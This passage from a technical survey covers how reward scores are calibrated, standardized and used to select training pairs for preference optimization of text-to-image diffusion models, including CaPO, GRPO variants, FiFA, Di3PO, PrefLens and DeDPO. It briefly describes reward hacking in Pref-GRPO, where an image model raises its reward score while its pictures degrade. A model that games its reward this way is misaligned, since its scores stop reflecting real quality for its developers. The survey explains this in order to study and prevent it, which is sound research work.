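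Calibration changes the margin, which CaPO's regression loss uses as its training target. In the first example, the best and worst images differ by 3 points before calibration and 0.71 after. Calibration also changes any sum or average of several rewards, so it can change which image ranks best overall.

### Calibration discards the level

The calibrated rewards for a prompt always average 0.5. The two win probabilities in each pair add up to 1, so the probabilities across all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs add up to $N(N-1)/2$. Dividing by $N-1$ gives the sum of the calibrated rewards, $N/2$, and dividing that by the $N$ images gives 0.5.

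The supplement to *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* includes histograms of the training data, which show raw scores of all sizes converted to calibrated rewards between 0 and 1, centered on 0.5. The win-rate calculation itself causes this centering, so it would appear even with a bad reward model.

Converting scores into win rates removes information about the overall quality of the set. If one image leads 15 equally poor ones by 3 points, its calibrated reward is 0.95, and it gets the same reward if all 16 are excellent and the lead is still 3 points. This loss matters little for a Bradley-Terry reward model, because preference training doesn't fix the absolute level of its scores.

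The absolute level of a VQAscore, by contrast, is informative. If the four VQAscores above were divided by ten, they would be 0.095, 0.090, 0.085 and 0.060. Images with these scores probably don't show what the prompt describes, but the ratios and the calibrated rewards would be unchanged. A developer who wants to exclude prompts on which every candidate fails therefore has to check the raw scores.

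Calibration preserves differences in spread between prompts. If a prompt's 16 images have nearly the same score, their calibrated rewards are all near 0.5 and every pair has a small margin. A prompt with big differences in score gets big margins. This is useful as long as a one-point gap means about the same thing on every prompt.

### The reward model's errors remain

Statistical calibration is a check of stated probabilities against people's actual choices. CaPO's calibration involves no such check: the wins are ones that the reward model predicts. In the earlier example of three imaginary reward models, Model 2 had tiny gaps and Model 3 had a huge gap between the two images on which people were most divided. Converting everything into win rates gives:

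| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.710 | 0.575 | 0.215 |
| Model 2 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.497 |
| Model 3 | 1.000 | 0.366 | 0.135 |

Model 2's calibrated rewards are almost equal, so they would have practically no effect on an average with other rewards. With Model 3, CaPO would train strongly on A against B, as would a method that used the raw gap. A reward model that systematically overrates saturated colors will also predict that saturated images win, so those images will have high calibrated rewards.

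CaPO's formula suits reward models whose score gaps already translate roughly into Bradley-Terry probabilities. Other conversions make weaker assumptions about the gaps, but each has a drawback.

### Standardizing each reward

The most common alternative comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This online method generates a group of images for a prompt and trains the model to make the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. How hard it pushes depends on each image's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

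$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

When combining several rewards, it matters whether they are standardized before or after they are added together. *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) standardizes each text-to-image reward before adding them, so that the one with the largest spread doesn't dominate the sum.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a further problem with adding rewards before standardizing them. Suppose a language model writes two answers, and each can pass or fail on two rewards. If one answer fails both and the other passes one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer passes both, the advantages are the same, so passing both rewards gives no larger an advantage than passing one. Standardizing each reward before adding changes the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41. Leaving out the division by the standard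 deviation also separates the two cases, but in a test on using software tools, the model trained that way failed to learn the required output format.

Applied to the four images on which the two rewards disagree, separate standardization gives a different winner:

| Image | Average of calibrated rewards | Average of standardized rewards | Average of percentile ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.628 | −0.16 | 0.5 |
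| B | 0.571 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.453 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.348 | −0.21 | 0.5 |

Image B wins because it is second best on the preference score and not far behind on VQAscore. Both rewards now have the same spread, so A's poor VQAscore counts against it.

However, standardization treats trivial differences like large ones. Scores of 0.903, 0.902, 0.901 and 0.900 get the same advantages as scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage", since training strongly reinforces gaps that may be only noise, and they link it to reward hacking. When they trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the score kept rising while the pictures degraded into oversaturated color at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

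Ban and colleagues standardize scores using the mean and standard deviation of the whole training batch instead of one prompt's images. Small score gaps between near-identical images then stay small, because the standard deviation also includes other prompts' scores. Their version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard, but they changed much else in the training recipe, so we can't tell from the gain how much the standardization contributed.

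Standardization is sensible for a reward such as HP, whose units have no meaning. It works best when the candidates for a prompt differ in quality.

### Percentile ranks

An image's percentile rank is the share of the other images that it beats, with ties counting as half. This is CaPO's formula with each win probability replaced by a definite win or loss. For example, the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 become percentile ranks of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

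Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) used this conversion for language models in *InfAlign* and proved two properties that CaPO's version lacks. First, the ranks don't change if the scores are rescaled in a way that preserves their order, so multiplying Model 2's scores by 100 would make no difference. Second, if no two outputs tie, the ranks of the base model's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for every prompt and every reward model. Percentile ranks therefore put different rewards on exactly the same scale, so two rewards that completely disagree cancel out, as the last column of the table shows.

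Their evidence for converting prompt by prompt comes from a reward model for helpfulness. They scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and plotted the scores against the ranks. The relation differed from prompt to prompt, so the same gap in score could correspond to different gaps in rank. Models they trained with percentile ranks had higher win rates than those trained with rival methods at the same amount of drift on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about equal win rates on summarization. A larger reward model, which agreed with people about 77% of the time, judged the responses.

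Ranks need more samples than win probabilities, because a near-tie counts as either 0 or 1 in a rank rather than as about 0.5. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 responses per prompt. By their formula, every rank is then within 0.14 of its true value with 95% probability, compared with within 0.35 for 15 responses.

Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between images, which would defeat the purpose of CaPO's regression loss. The best of 16 images would always get 1 and the worst 0, so that pair would have a margin of 1 on every prompt, no matter how much the images differed.

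CaPO's calibrated reward can behave like a raw score or a percentile rank, depending on the size of the gaps between scores. When all the gaps are much smaller than 1, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and the calibrated reward is close to 0.5 plus a quarter of the difference between the image's score and the average score of the others. When the gaps are much larger than 1, each win probability is close to 0 or 1, and the result is close to a percentile rank. The size of the gaps depends on the reward model's units. Percentile ranks are the safer choice if the reward model orders images reliably but the sizes of the gaps can't be trusted.

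### Asking a judge about each pair

A win rate can also come from direct comparisons, without scores. In Pref-GRPO, a vision-language model compares pairs of images from the group and picks the better one in each pair. An image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and GRPO then standardizes these win rates like any other reward.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. As a control, they also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates by checking which image in each pair had the higher score, which amounts to using percentile ranks. They tested the models on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, and on GenEval, which checks for things like the right objects, counts and colors:

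| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores, converted into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the model's stability to training on relative preferences, and converting the scores to win rates did visibly reduce the drift toward dark images. However, the conversion accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained over raw scores on UniGenBench. The rest came with the switch to a different judge model that reasons before it answers, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing pairs from the benefit of a better judge.

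The illusory advantage explanation is also incomplete. If a judge ranks eight images consistently and without ties, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1. After standardization, the best image has an advantage of 1.53 and the worst has −1.53, even if all eight are nearly identical. The conversion prevents unusual gaps between scores from distorting the advantages, but it doesn't shrink the advantages when a group contains nothing worth learning.

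In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, changing only whether the judge rated images individually or compared them in pairs. They measured the win rate as how often HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image higher than the original model's. The win rate was 56.2% when the judge rated each image alone from 1 to 10, and 62.6% when it compared pairs. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's single-image ratings being too coarse to separate similar images.

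Pairwise judges can favor the image they see first. Pref-GRPO's released code queries the judge once per pair and always shows the earlier image in the group first. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the image shown first won 62.5% of the time, so the first image in a group had an average reward of 0.625 and the last had 0.376, regardless of what they looked like. Chang and colleagues query the judge in both orders and add up its log-odds, which cancels a constant preference for the first position. This raised the win rate from 62.6% to 66.4%. People also preferred the resulting model to the one trained with a single order in 54.6% of 1,500 judgments. With Pref-GRPO's own judge, the improvement was only 2.2 points, less than the typical difference between training runs.

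A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores could produce these preferences, so the win rates have no underlying order to preserve.

The win rate's definition doesn't require scores, so a pairwise judge's probabilities could replace the sigmoid directly. The main obstacle to using such judges for CaPO is computing time. Wang and colleagues measured 7 seconds of judging per training step for groups of eight and 22 seconds for groups of 16, compared with 3 and 5 seconds for ordinary scores. CaPO's training set has 100,000 prompts with 16 images each, which takes 1.6 million scores per reward model. Comparing every pair of images within each prompt in both orders would take 24 million judgments.

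## Selecting pairs with a single preference signal

The simplest way to select a pair with a single reward model is to generate $N$ images and take the highest-scoring one as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* does this when it uses one reward. Human-labeled datasets already contain pairs, so developers instead choose which pairs to keep and how much to trust each label.

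### The best and worst of N

Generating more candidates widens the margin, but each doubling adds less than the one before. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and worst image is as follows:

| Candidates per prompt | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Images for 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 800,000 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1.6 million |
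| 32 | 4.14 | 3.2 million |

Going from 16 to 32 candidates requires another 1.6 million images and widens the gap by about a sixth. Training compute stays the same because each prompt still supplies one pair. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' choice of 16.

A larger $N$ also makes it more likely that a reward model error decides the winner. Suppose 1 image in 50 has a flaw that the reward model overrates, such as garish color. The chance that at least one candidate has this flaw is 15% with 8 candidates, 28% with 16 and 48% with 32. If the flaw raises the score enough, that image becomes the winner. So extra candidates help only if the reward model is reliable on the images it scores highest.

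### Filtering human-labeled pairs

Yang and colleagues applied the preference for wide margins to pairs that people had already labeled. Their method, FiFA, gives every pair in a dataset an importance score and trains on the pairs with the highest scores:

$$f = |r(x^+,c) - r(x^-,c)| + \alpha\, q(c) + \gamma \log d_k(c)$$

The first term is the margin, measured with a reward model trained on the same dataset (PickScore for Pick-a-Pic). The second is prompt quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo rates each prompt for clarity, suitable difficulty and freedom from errors, and gives 0 to sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts. The third is prompt diversity. The term $d_k(c)$ is the distance from the prompt's embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, so an unusual prompt scores higher than one with many near-copies. FiFA also starts with a limit of five pairs per prompt. Yang and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and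 $\gamma$ to 0.5.

The margin is an absolute value, so it doesn't depend on which image the person chose. A pair also gets a high score when PickScore is much higher for the rejected image, and the pair keeps its human label.

The prompt terms correct for the tendency of margin-based selection to favor prompts with lower quality and less varied wording. The widest-margin pairs in Pick-a-Pic had an average prompt quality of 5.71, compared with 6.81 for the whole dataset. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average rose to 7.84. Selecting on prompt quality and diversity alone did little to improve the trained model's PickScore, but combining them with the margin helped slightly. A subset chosen for narrow margins gave the worst result.

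FiFA kept 5,000 of about 850,000 pairs. Training SDXL on them took 18.3 GPU hours, including the time to score the data, compared with 1,760.4 hours for the full dataset. Yang and colleagues then had three annotators compare the two models' images for each of 400 prompts. The annotators preferred the FiFA model's image 54.8% of the time and the full-data model's image 37.0%.

However, this was not a controlled comparison. The full-data SDXL model was a checkpoint that others had released, and Yang and colleagues estimated its GPU hours by timing 20 training steps and scaling up to 1,000. Their model trained for 100 steps. Much of the reduction in GPU hours therefore comes from shorter training, and the two models may differ in other settings. The difference in automatic scores was also much smaller than the difference in human votes. On Pick-a-Pic test prompts, PickScore averaged 22.76 with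 FiFA and 22.73 with the full data.

The evidence is stronger for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), an older and smaller model that Yang and colleagues trained themselves, both on the full data and with FiFA. Its PickScore rose from 20.82 to 21.19 with the full data and to 21.64 with FiFA. FiFA also used PickScore to select the pairs, which gives it an advantage on that measure, but the FiFA model scored higher on HPSv2 too.

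The number of pairs also mattered on SD1.5, where PickScore rose as the selected set grew to about 5,000 pairs and then fell. Yang and colleagues explain that a very small set leads the model to overfit a few prompts, while a large one includes pairs with narrow margins or poor prompts. They expect the best size to depend on the quality of the original dataset. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline when they extended a set of 5,000 top-ranked Pick-a-Pic pairs toward 100,000, even though every pair had a human label. They too used PickScore both to rank the pairs and to evaluate the result.

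Filtering also reduced how often the model made harmful images. Yang and colleagues generated 200 images for each of three prompts ("a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl"), and three of the authors labeled each image as harmful or not, mostly looking for nudity and vulgarity. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic raised the rate of harmful images by at least 30% on every prompt, while the FiFA model's rate was below the original model's. Three prompts are a narrow test, but the result is plausible because Pick-a-Pic's users asked for a lot of sexual content, and a model trained on their preferences learns from those images too.

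### Wide margins against hard pairs

The main argument for choosing pairs with wide margins is that their labels are more reliable. A single person's choice contradicts the majority 45% of the time when 55% of people prefer one image, but only 5% of the time when 95% do. Yang and colleagues found that most pairs in Pick-a-Pic have narrow margins, and in the examples they show, the two images often differ only in style.

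The argument for hard pairs starts from the sigmoid weight in DPO's updates, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap has almost no effect. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used this observation to select training pairs for language models. They computed the implicit reward of both answers in every pair, using a preference-trained model and its earlier checkpoint. They then trained a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest values of the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's.

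With GPT-4o as the judge, DPO on this 10% beat DPO on a random 10% for all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points in win rate after a correction for answer length. It also beat DPO on the full data for three of the four. But when Qi and colleagues trained reward models, the full data gave higher overall accuracy than the selected pairs on three datasets.

The smallest gaps include negative ones, so the rule first selects pairs that the aligned model ranks contrary to their labels, followed by pairs with small positive gaps. Some of these pairs show preferences that the model had not learned, while others are probably mislabeled. The rule prioritizes negative gaps even though Qi and colleagues call them undesirable in their theoretical argument.

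These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A reward margin estimates how clearly people prefer the winner. An implicit reward gap shows how far a particular model has learned to favor it. A pair can have a wide reward margin and a small implicit gap:

| | The model does not separate the images yet | The model already favors the winner |
|---|---|---|
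| People clearly prefer one image | Reliable label, much to learn | Reliable label, little to learn |
| People are divided | Strong push from an unreliable label | Weak push from an unreliable label |

At the start of Diffusion-DPO training, every implicit gap is zero, so every pair has the same weight. The gradient argument for preferring pairs with narrow *reward* margins therefore applies only later, once the model has learned the easy pairs.

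The datasets matter too. In UltraFeedback, one of the four that Qi and colleagues used, an automatic scorer rated several answers to each question, and each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Selecting pairs with small implicit gaps from UltraFeedback therefore means selecting hard pairs that already have wide margins (the top left cell of the table). Pick-a-Pic's pairs were not screened for wide margins in this way.

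There is also a statistical reason to avoid both extremes. Yang and colleagues support wide margins with a theorem that more distinct pairs allow more accurate estimates of the reward. But the theorem assumes that each pair reveals its reward gap plus some noise, whereas a human label reveals only which image won. Suppose that pairs differ only in how far apart their images are on a single quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label gives about how much people value that quality is proportional to

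$$m^2\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the true gap in reward. This is zero when the images are equal and peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of people prefer the winner. At a gap of 0.5 the information is 13% of the maximum, and at a gap of 6 it is 20%, because everyone already knows how the comparison will turn out. The most informative pair has a clear winner without being a foregone conclusion.

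An experiment with images also found that a moderate threshold worked best. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on pairs of partly denoised images. At each denoising step, the method draws four possible next states, scores them with a reward model designed for noisy images, and pairs the best with the worst if the gap between them meets a threshold. The gap is the difference between two probabilities that add up to 1, so a threshold of 0.5 requires the winner's probability to be at least 0.75. A higher threshold gives clearer pairs but fewer of them. On SD1.5, PickScore was 21.22 with a threshold of 0.3, 21.57 with 0.5 and 21.35 with 0.6. The best result, 21.69, came from varying the threshold between 0.35 and 0.5, with lower values at the later steps, where the candidates differ less.

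### Controlling what differs within a pair

A wide margin shows that one image is better, but not why. If the winner has correct spelling, a nicer background and warmer light, training will reinforce all three. In *Di3PO*, Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by building pairs that differ only in the feature they wanted to improve, the spelling of words inside images.

Each pair started from a correctly spelled word and a copy with 20% of its letters changed at random. A language model, Gemini 2.5, wrote a description of a background. The image generator Imagen 3 then produced one wide image with two panels that shared this background, with the correct word on the left and the misspelled one on the right. Software cut the image in half to give a winner and a loser. Gemini then checked that the backgrounds matched and the words differed, and pairs that failed were discarded.

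This should help because the Diffusion-DPO loss subtracts the loser's change in denoising error from the winner's. In regions where the two images are identical and receive the same noise, these changes nearly cancel, so the update comes mostly from the letters. They do not cancel exactly because the network's prediction for one part of an image also depends on the rest. CaPO, however, draws noise separately for each image, so the background terms would cancel only on average over many draws.

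Reddy and colleagues trained SDXL on 300 such pairs and tested it on 2,000 new prompts, using text-recognition software to read the words in the images:

| SDXL version | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 72.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the winners alone | 72.1% |
| DPO on pairs with different backgrounds | 74.5% |
| DPO on matched pairs (Di3PO) | 64.6% |

Training on the winning images alone made no difference (second row), so SDXL's improvement did not come from simply copying images by Imagen 3, which is better at spelling. On Stable Diffusion 3, matched pairs reduced the error rate from 67.6% to 57.6%. Both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 still got most words wrong. The method also depends on losing images that resemble the model's own mistakes. Reddy and colleagues based their misspellings on SDXL's tendency to repeat and drop letters.

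In *Seeing Through Preferences*, Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) made matched pairs without a second image generator. Their method, PrefLens, starts with an image that a person preferred and makes 100 damaged copies of it, each with 3 to 11 random alterations, such as blur, noise, color shifts, warping or the removal of a region. The copies form what Bansal and colleagues call a local preference neighborhood, and the original image is the winner against each copy.

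Using all 100 copies would be repetitive, so PrefLens scores each copy on ImageReward and on an aesthetic model and treats the two scores as coordinates. It drops copies less than 0.5 from the original, since the difference may be too small to matter. It then groups the remaining copies into clusters and, from each cluster, picks losers that are far apart.

Bansal and colleagues applied this to a dataset of 7,459 human-labeled pairs and trained with Diffusion-DPO. The table shows how often images from the trained model beat those from the original one, averaged over five automatic scores:

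| Source of the losers | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| The images that people rejected | 50.1% | 47.3% |
| One lightly altered copy per winner (AugMix) | 48.2% | 20.0% |
| All the damaged copies | 61.4% | 70.4% |
| Damaged copies selected by PrefLens | 69.2% | 73.7% |

ImageReward and one of the two aesthetic scores in this average were also used to help select the losers, but the improvement holds for the other three scores. Human annotators also preferred the PrefLens images. Three annotators ranked images from the original SDXL, SDXL trained on the human pairs, and SDXL trained with PrefLens, using 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They ranked PrefLens first 60% to 69% of the time and each of the other two models first at most 22% of the time.

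When SDXL was trained on losers made with AugMix, an existing technique for making altered copies of images, it lost to the original model on most prompts. Bansal and colleagues looked at the images and found that many of the losers were almost indistinguishable from the winners, in quality as well as content. This suggests that the loser in a hard pair should be close to the winner in content but clearly worse in quality, as the useful losers in PrefLens and Di3PO are.

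The losing images in PrefLens are limited to damage that image-processing software can produce. A diffusion model is more likely to draw an extra finger than to leave compression artifacts, and it learns nothing about extra fingers from a blurred copy of a good hand. Bansal and colleagues propose basing future alterations on the mistakes the model makes.

### Keeping winners that lead on several scores

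Filtering can also make existing pairs more consistent without new images. The latent reward model, which scores partly denoised images, needed such a filter because it was trained on human labels for finished images. A person might choose an image for its fine detail even though it fits the prompt less well. Heavy noise hides that detail but leaves the overall composition visible, so the person's choice may be wrong for the noisy version.

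*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* measured how common such mixed pairs are in the first version of Pick-a-Pic. Nearly half of the winners had a lower aesthetic score than the loser, and about 40% had a lower CLIP score. More than 70% scored lower on at least one of the two.

The paper's remedy, multi-preference consistent filtering, keeps a pair only if the winner does well on all three of aesthetics, CLIP and VQAscore. The filter applies to the reward model's training data. The reward model then selects pairs for the diffusion model. The developers tried three versions, each of which required the winner to at least tie on CLIP and VQAscore, and compared the resulting SD1.5 models:

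| Rule on aesthetics | Pairs kept | Aesthetic score | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter on any score | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| Winner must at least tie | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| Winner may trail by up to 0.5 | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| Winner may trail by up to 1 | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

The strictest filter, which keeps only pairs whose winner leads or ties on everything, made the reward model rely mainly on beauty and little on the prompt. This is probably because beauty alone is enough to predict the label when the more beautiful image always wins, and this model detects beauty more easily than a match with the prompt. The developers chose the middle rule as the best balance. Consistent winners therefore don't guarantee that a model learns all the qualities on which they win, which also matters when several rewards conflict.

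### Grading the labels

Filters either keep a pair or drop it. A graded label lets a close pair stay in the data with less influence. Yang and colleagues tested a loss of this kind, adapted from a proposal by Eric Mitchell. It mixes the ordinary DPO loss with the loss for the reversed pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{graded}} = (1-\omega)\,\mathcal{L}(x^+, x^-) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}(x^-, x^+)$$

Here $\omega$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the loser is the better image. If $\omega$ is 0.25, the loss is lowest when the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by 1.1, since $\sigma(1.1)$ is 0.75. If $\omega$ is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the two implicit rewards are equal. In ordinary DPO, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With this loss, FiFA's 5,000 pairs still gave better results than the alternatives in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so using probabilities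 as labels did not remove the benefit of selecting pairs.

SmPO-Diffusion (Yunhong Lu and colleagues, 2025) also replaces all-or-nothing labels with smoothed ones based on a reward model. Instead of adding random noise to a finished image, it uses inversion to estimate the noise that could have produced the image. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) lists its results on GenEval, which tests objects, counts and colors. SDXL scored 55.1 originally, 57.2 with Diffusion-DPO and 57.9 with SmPO-Diffusion. For SD1.5, the scores were 42.4, 43.3 and 42.9. SmPO-Diffusion therefore had no consistent advantage over all-or-nothing labels on this test, although GenEval mostly does not measure the general visual quality that smoothed labels might improve.

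### Correcting the labels with a few human ones

Grading does not help if the reward model or AI judge is systematically wrong. Pham and colleagues found that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on 83% of the pairs in their Pick-a-Pic subset. Where it disagreed with them, it tended to favor a coherent style and give too little weight to photographic realism. Training on its labels would pass this bias on to the image model.

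Their method, DeDPO, uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[\ell(\hat z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for a pair, $\hat z$ is the judge's label and $z$ is the human one. The first average uses the judge's label on every pair. The second covers only pairs that also have a human label and measures how much the loss changes when that label replaces the judge's. If the judge's labels make the loss 0.05 too low on average, the second term is about 0.05 and cancels the error. This works however bad the judge is, as long as the human-labeled pairs are a random sample of the whole set, but the estimate of the bias is noisy when there are few of them.

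The correction deliberately overshoots the human label on individual pairs. Each training batch contained equal numbers of pairs with and without human labels, which doubles the correction. If the judge labels an image 0 and a person labels it 1, the effective label is 2. The excess compensates for similar mistakes on pairs that no person checked. The loss for such a pair also has no minimum, so the push toward the human choice never fades, unlike in ordinary DPO.

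Pham and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from the top of a PickScore ranking of Pick-a-Pic, kept the human labels on 1,250 of them and had Qwen2.5-VL label the rest. The results for SDXL were:

| Labels used for training | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 22.57 | 6.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from the judge, mixed | 22.61 | 6.71 |
| The same labels with DeDPO's correction | 22.83 | 6.99 |
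| 5,000 human | 22.84 | 7.01 |

On SD1.5, mixing in the judge's labels without correction lowered PickScore from 21.76 to 21.71, while the corrected version reached 21.91. On another dataset, where the judge agreed with people about 93% of the time, the correction made little difference because there was less bias to remove.

About 20 people also compared roughly 800 pairs of images for each matchup. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected model to the mixed-label one 54.1% of the time (95% confidence interval: 50.4% to 57.7%). They preferred the model with 5,000 human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time, so a small gap remains, though the automatic scores barely show it.

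The experiment relied on more human judgment than its 1,250 labels, because PickScore, which chose the pairs, was trained on the whole Pick-a-Pic dataset. But the correction still helped when Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly drawn pairs.

With CLIP as the judge, its labels matched human labels only 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the corrected model still did nearly as well as with Qwen2.5-VL. When Pham and colleagues instead flipped labels at random until 50% were correct, the corrected model's PickScore was 21.65, below the 21.76 from human labels alone. So the judge's agreement with people doesn't fully explain how useful its labels are.

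### Using every candidate

Taking the best and worst of 16 images leaves 14 unused. Listwise methods train on the whole group. Diffusion LPO, for example, models a ranking as a series of choices, starting with the best image from the whole group, then the best of those that remain, and so on. It uses the order of the images but ignores how much better each image is than the next.

Wang and colleagues designed a listwise method, Diffusion LAIR, that uses the gaps as well. It turns the scores for a prompt into shares that add up to 1, then subtracts the average share to get a weight for each image:

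$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)} - \frac{1}{N}$$

With $\tau = 1$, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.39, −0.01, −0.16 and −0.22. The weights add up to zero, so training raises some images and lowers others. The second-best image has a slightly negative weight because the exponential gives the best image most of the total.

The loss multiplies each weight by the image's implicit reward $s_i$ and adds a penalty on large values:

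$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LAIR}} = -\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

It is lowest when $s_i = N w_i / 2\lambda$, so every image has a definite target. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the targets closer to zero and the model closer to the reference.

Pick-a-Pic has several pairs for many prompts, so Wang and colleagues merged these into lists and scored every image with PickScore to train models with LAIR. On GenEval, SDXL scored 59.2 with LAIR and 57.2 with Diffusion-DPO. The difference was much larger on SD1.5, which scored 51.4 with LAIR and 43.3 with Diffusion-DPO. However, the published Diffusion-DPO models were trained on human choices, while the LAIR models were trained on PickScore's scores, so these differences combine the effects of using lists and changing the labels.

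A separate experiment on SD1.5 isolates what the scores contribute. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the information and measured the results with ImageReward, which played no role in training:

| Information used in training | ImageReward |
|---|---|
| Order only, with RankDPO (an earlier listwise method) | 0.398 |
| Order only, with LAIR | 0.579 |
| Only which image is best, with LAIR | 0.780 |
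| Full scores, with LAIR | 0.811 |

Most of the benefit came from knowing which image was best, and the sizes of the gaps between scores added a little more. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks did worse than using only the identity of the best image, because even spacing exaggerates small differences among the middle images and understates the lead of an outstanding one.

Training on lists also takes more compute and memory than training on pairs. Each update requires the denoising error of every image under both the trained model and the reference model, so a list of 16 requires errors for 16 images instead of two. Wang and colleagues capped the length of their lists to save memory.

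## Selecting pairs from Pareto frontiers when rewards disagree

Choosing the best and worst images for a prompt is harder when several rewards disagree. A developer can add the scores, but then has to decide how to weight beauty against fidelity. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* argues that developers often choose these weights by rule of thumb, and that the best weights may differ from prompt to prompt. Its method, CaPO, therefore selects pairs by Pareto dominance, which needs no weights.

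### Dominance and the two frontiers

One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. For rewards numbered 1 to $L$, image $x$ dominates $x'$ when

$$R^{(j)}(x) \ge R^{(j)}(x') \;\text{ for every } j, \quad \text{and} \quad R^{(j)}(x) > R^{(j)}(x') \;\text{ for at least one } j$$

The upper frontier consists of the images that no other image dominates. The lower frontier consists of the images that dominate no other. Here are six images for one prompt, with calibrated rewards (estimated win rates against the prompt's other images) for prompt match and aesthetics:

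| Image | Prompt match | Aesthetics | Average | Images it dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.550 | E |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 | D, F |
| C | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.550 | F |
| D | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 | none |
| E | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.450 | none |
| F | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.350 | none |

A matches the prompt best, C is the most attractive, and B does fairly well on both. No image beats any of these three on both rewards, so A, B and C form the upper frontier. D, E and F don't beat any image on both rewards, so they form the lower frontier.

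The second condition appears in *ParetoSlider* (2026), a method for adjusting the balance between rewards after training, but not in CaPO's definition. Without it, two images with identical scores would dominate each other, so neither would be on the upper frontier. Exact ties on every reward are rare with continuous scores, so the omission probably makes no practical difference.

### Parrot, the forerunner

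*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already used dominance to choose which generated images a model should learn from. It uses reinforcement learning with four rewards: aesthetics, human preference, prompt match, and how positive a feeling the image evokes. Six people worked on both *Parrot* and CaPO, but *Parrot*'s first author is Seung Hyun Lee, not the Kyungmin Lee who led CaPO.

Parrot uses a second network to add detail to the prompt, and the image model generates a batch of images from the result. Parrot compares every pair of images in the batch and keeps those that no other image dominates. Only these images contribute to the update, which trains both networks. Parrot repeats this for each reward, adding a marker naming the reward to the prompt and weighting the update by that reward's scores. After training, Parrot adds all the markers to a user's prompt at once.

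Parrot's algorithm keeps individual images, although Ba and colleagues describe it as selecting pairs. It ignores the dominated images, so it has no losers. Diffusion-DPO and CaPO both need a loser to compare with the winner, and CaPO added the lower frontier to supply one.

### Frontier-based rejection sampling

CaPO's selection rule, frontier-based rejection sampling (FRS), works as follows for each prompt:

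1. Generate 16 images, score each one with every reward model, and calibrate the scores.
2. Compare every image with every other. Put the images that no other image dominates on the upper frontier.
3. Put the images that dominate no other on the lower frontier.
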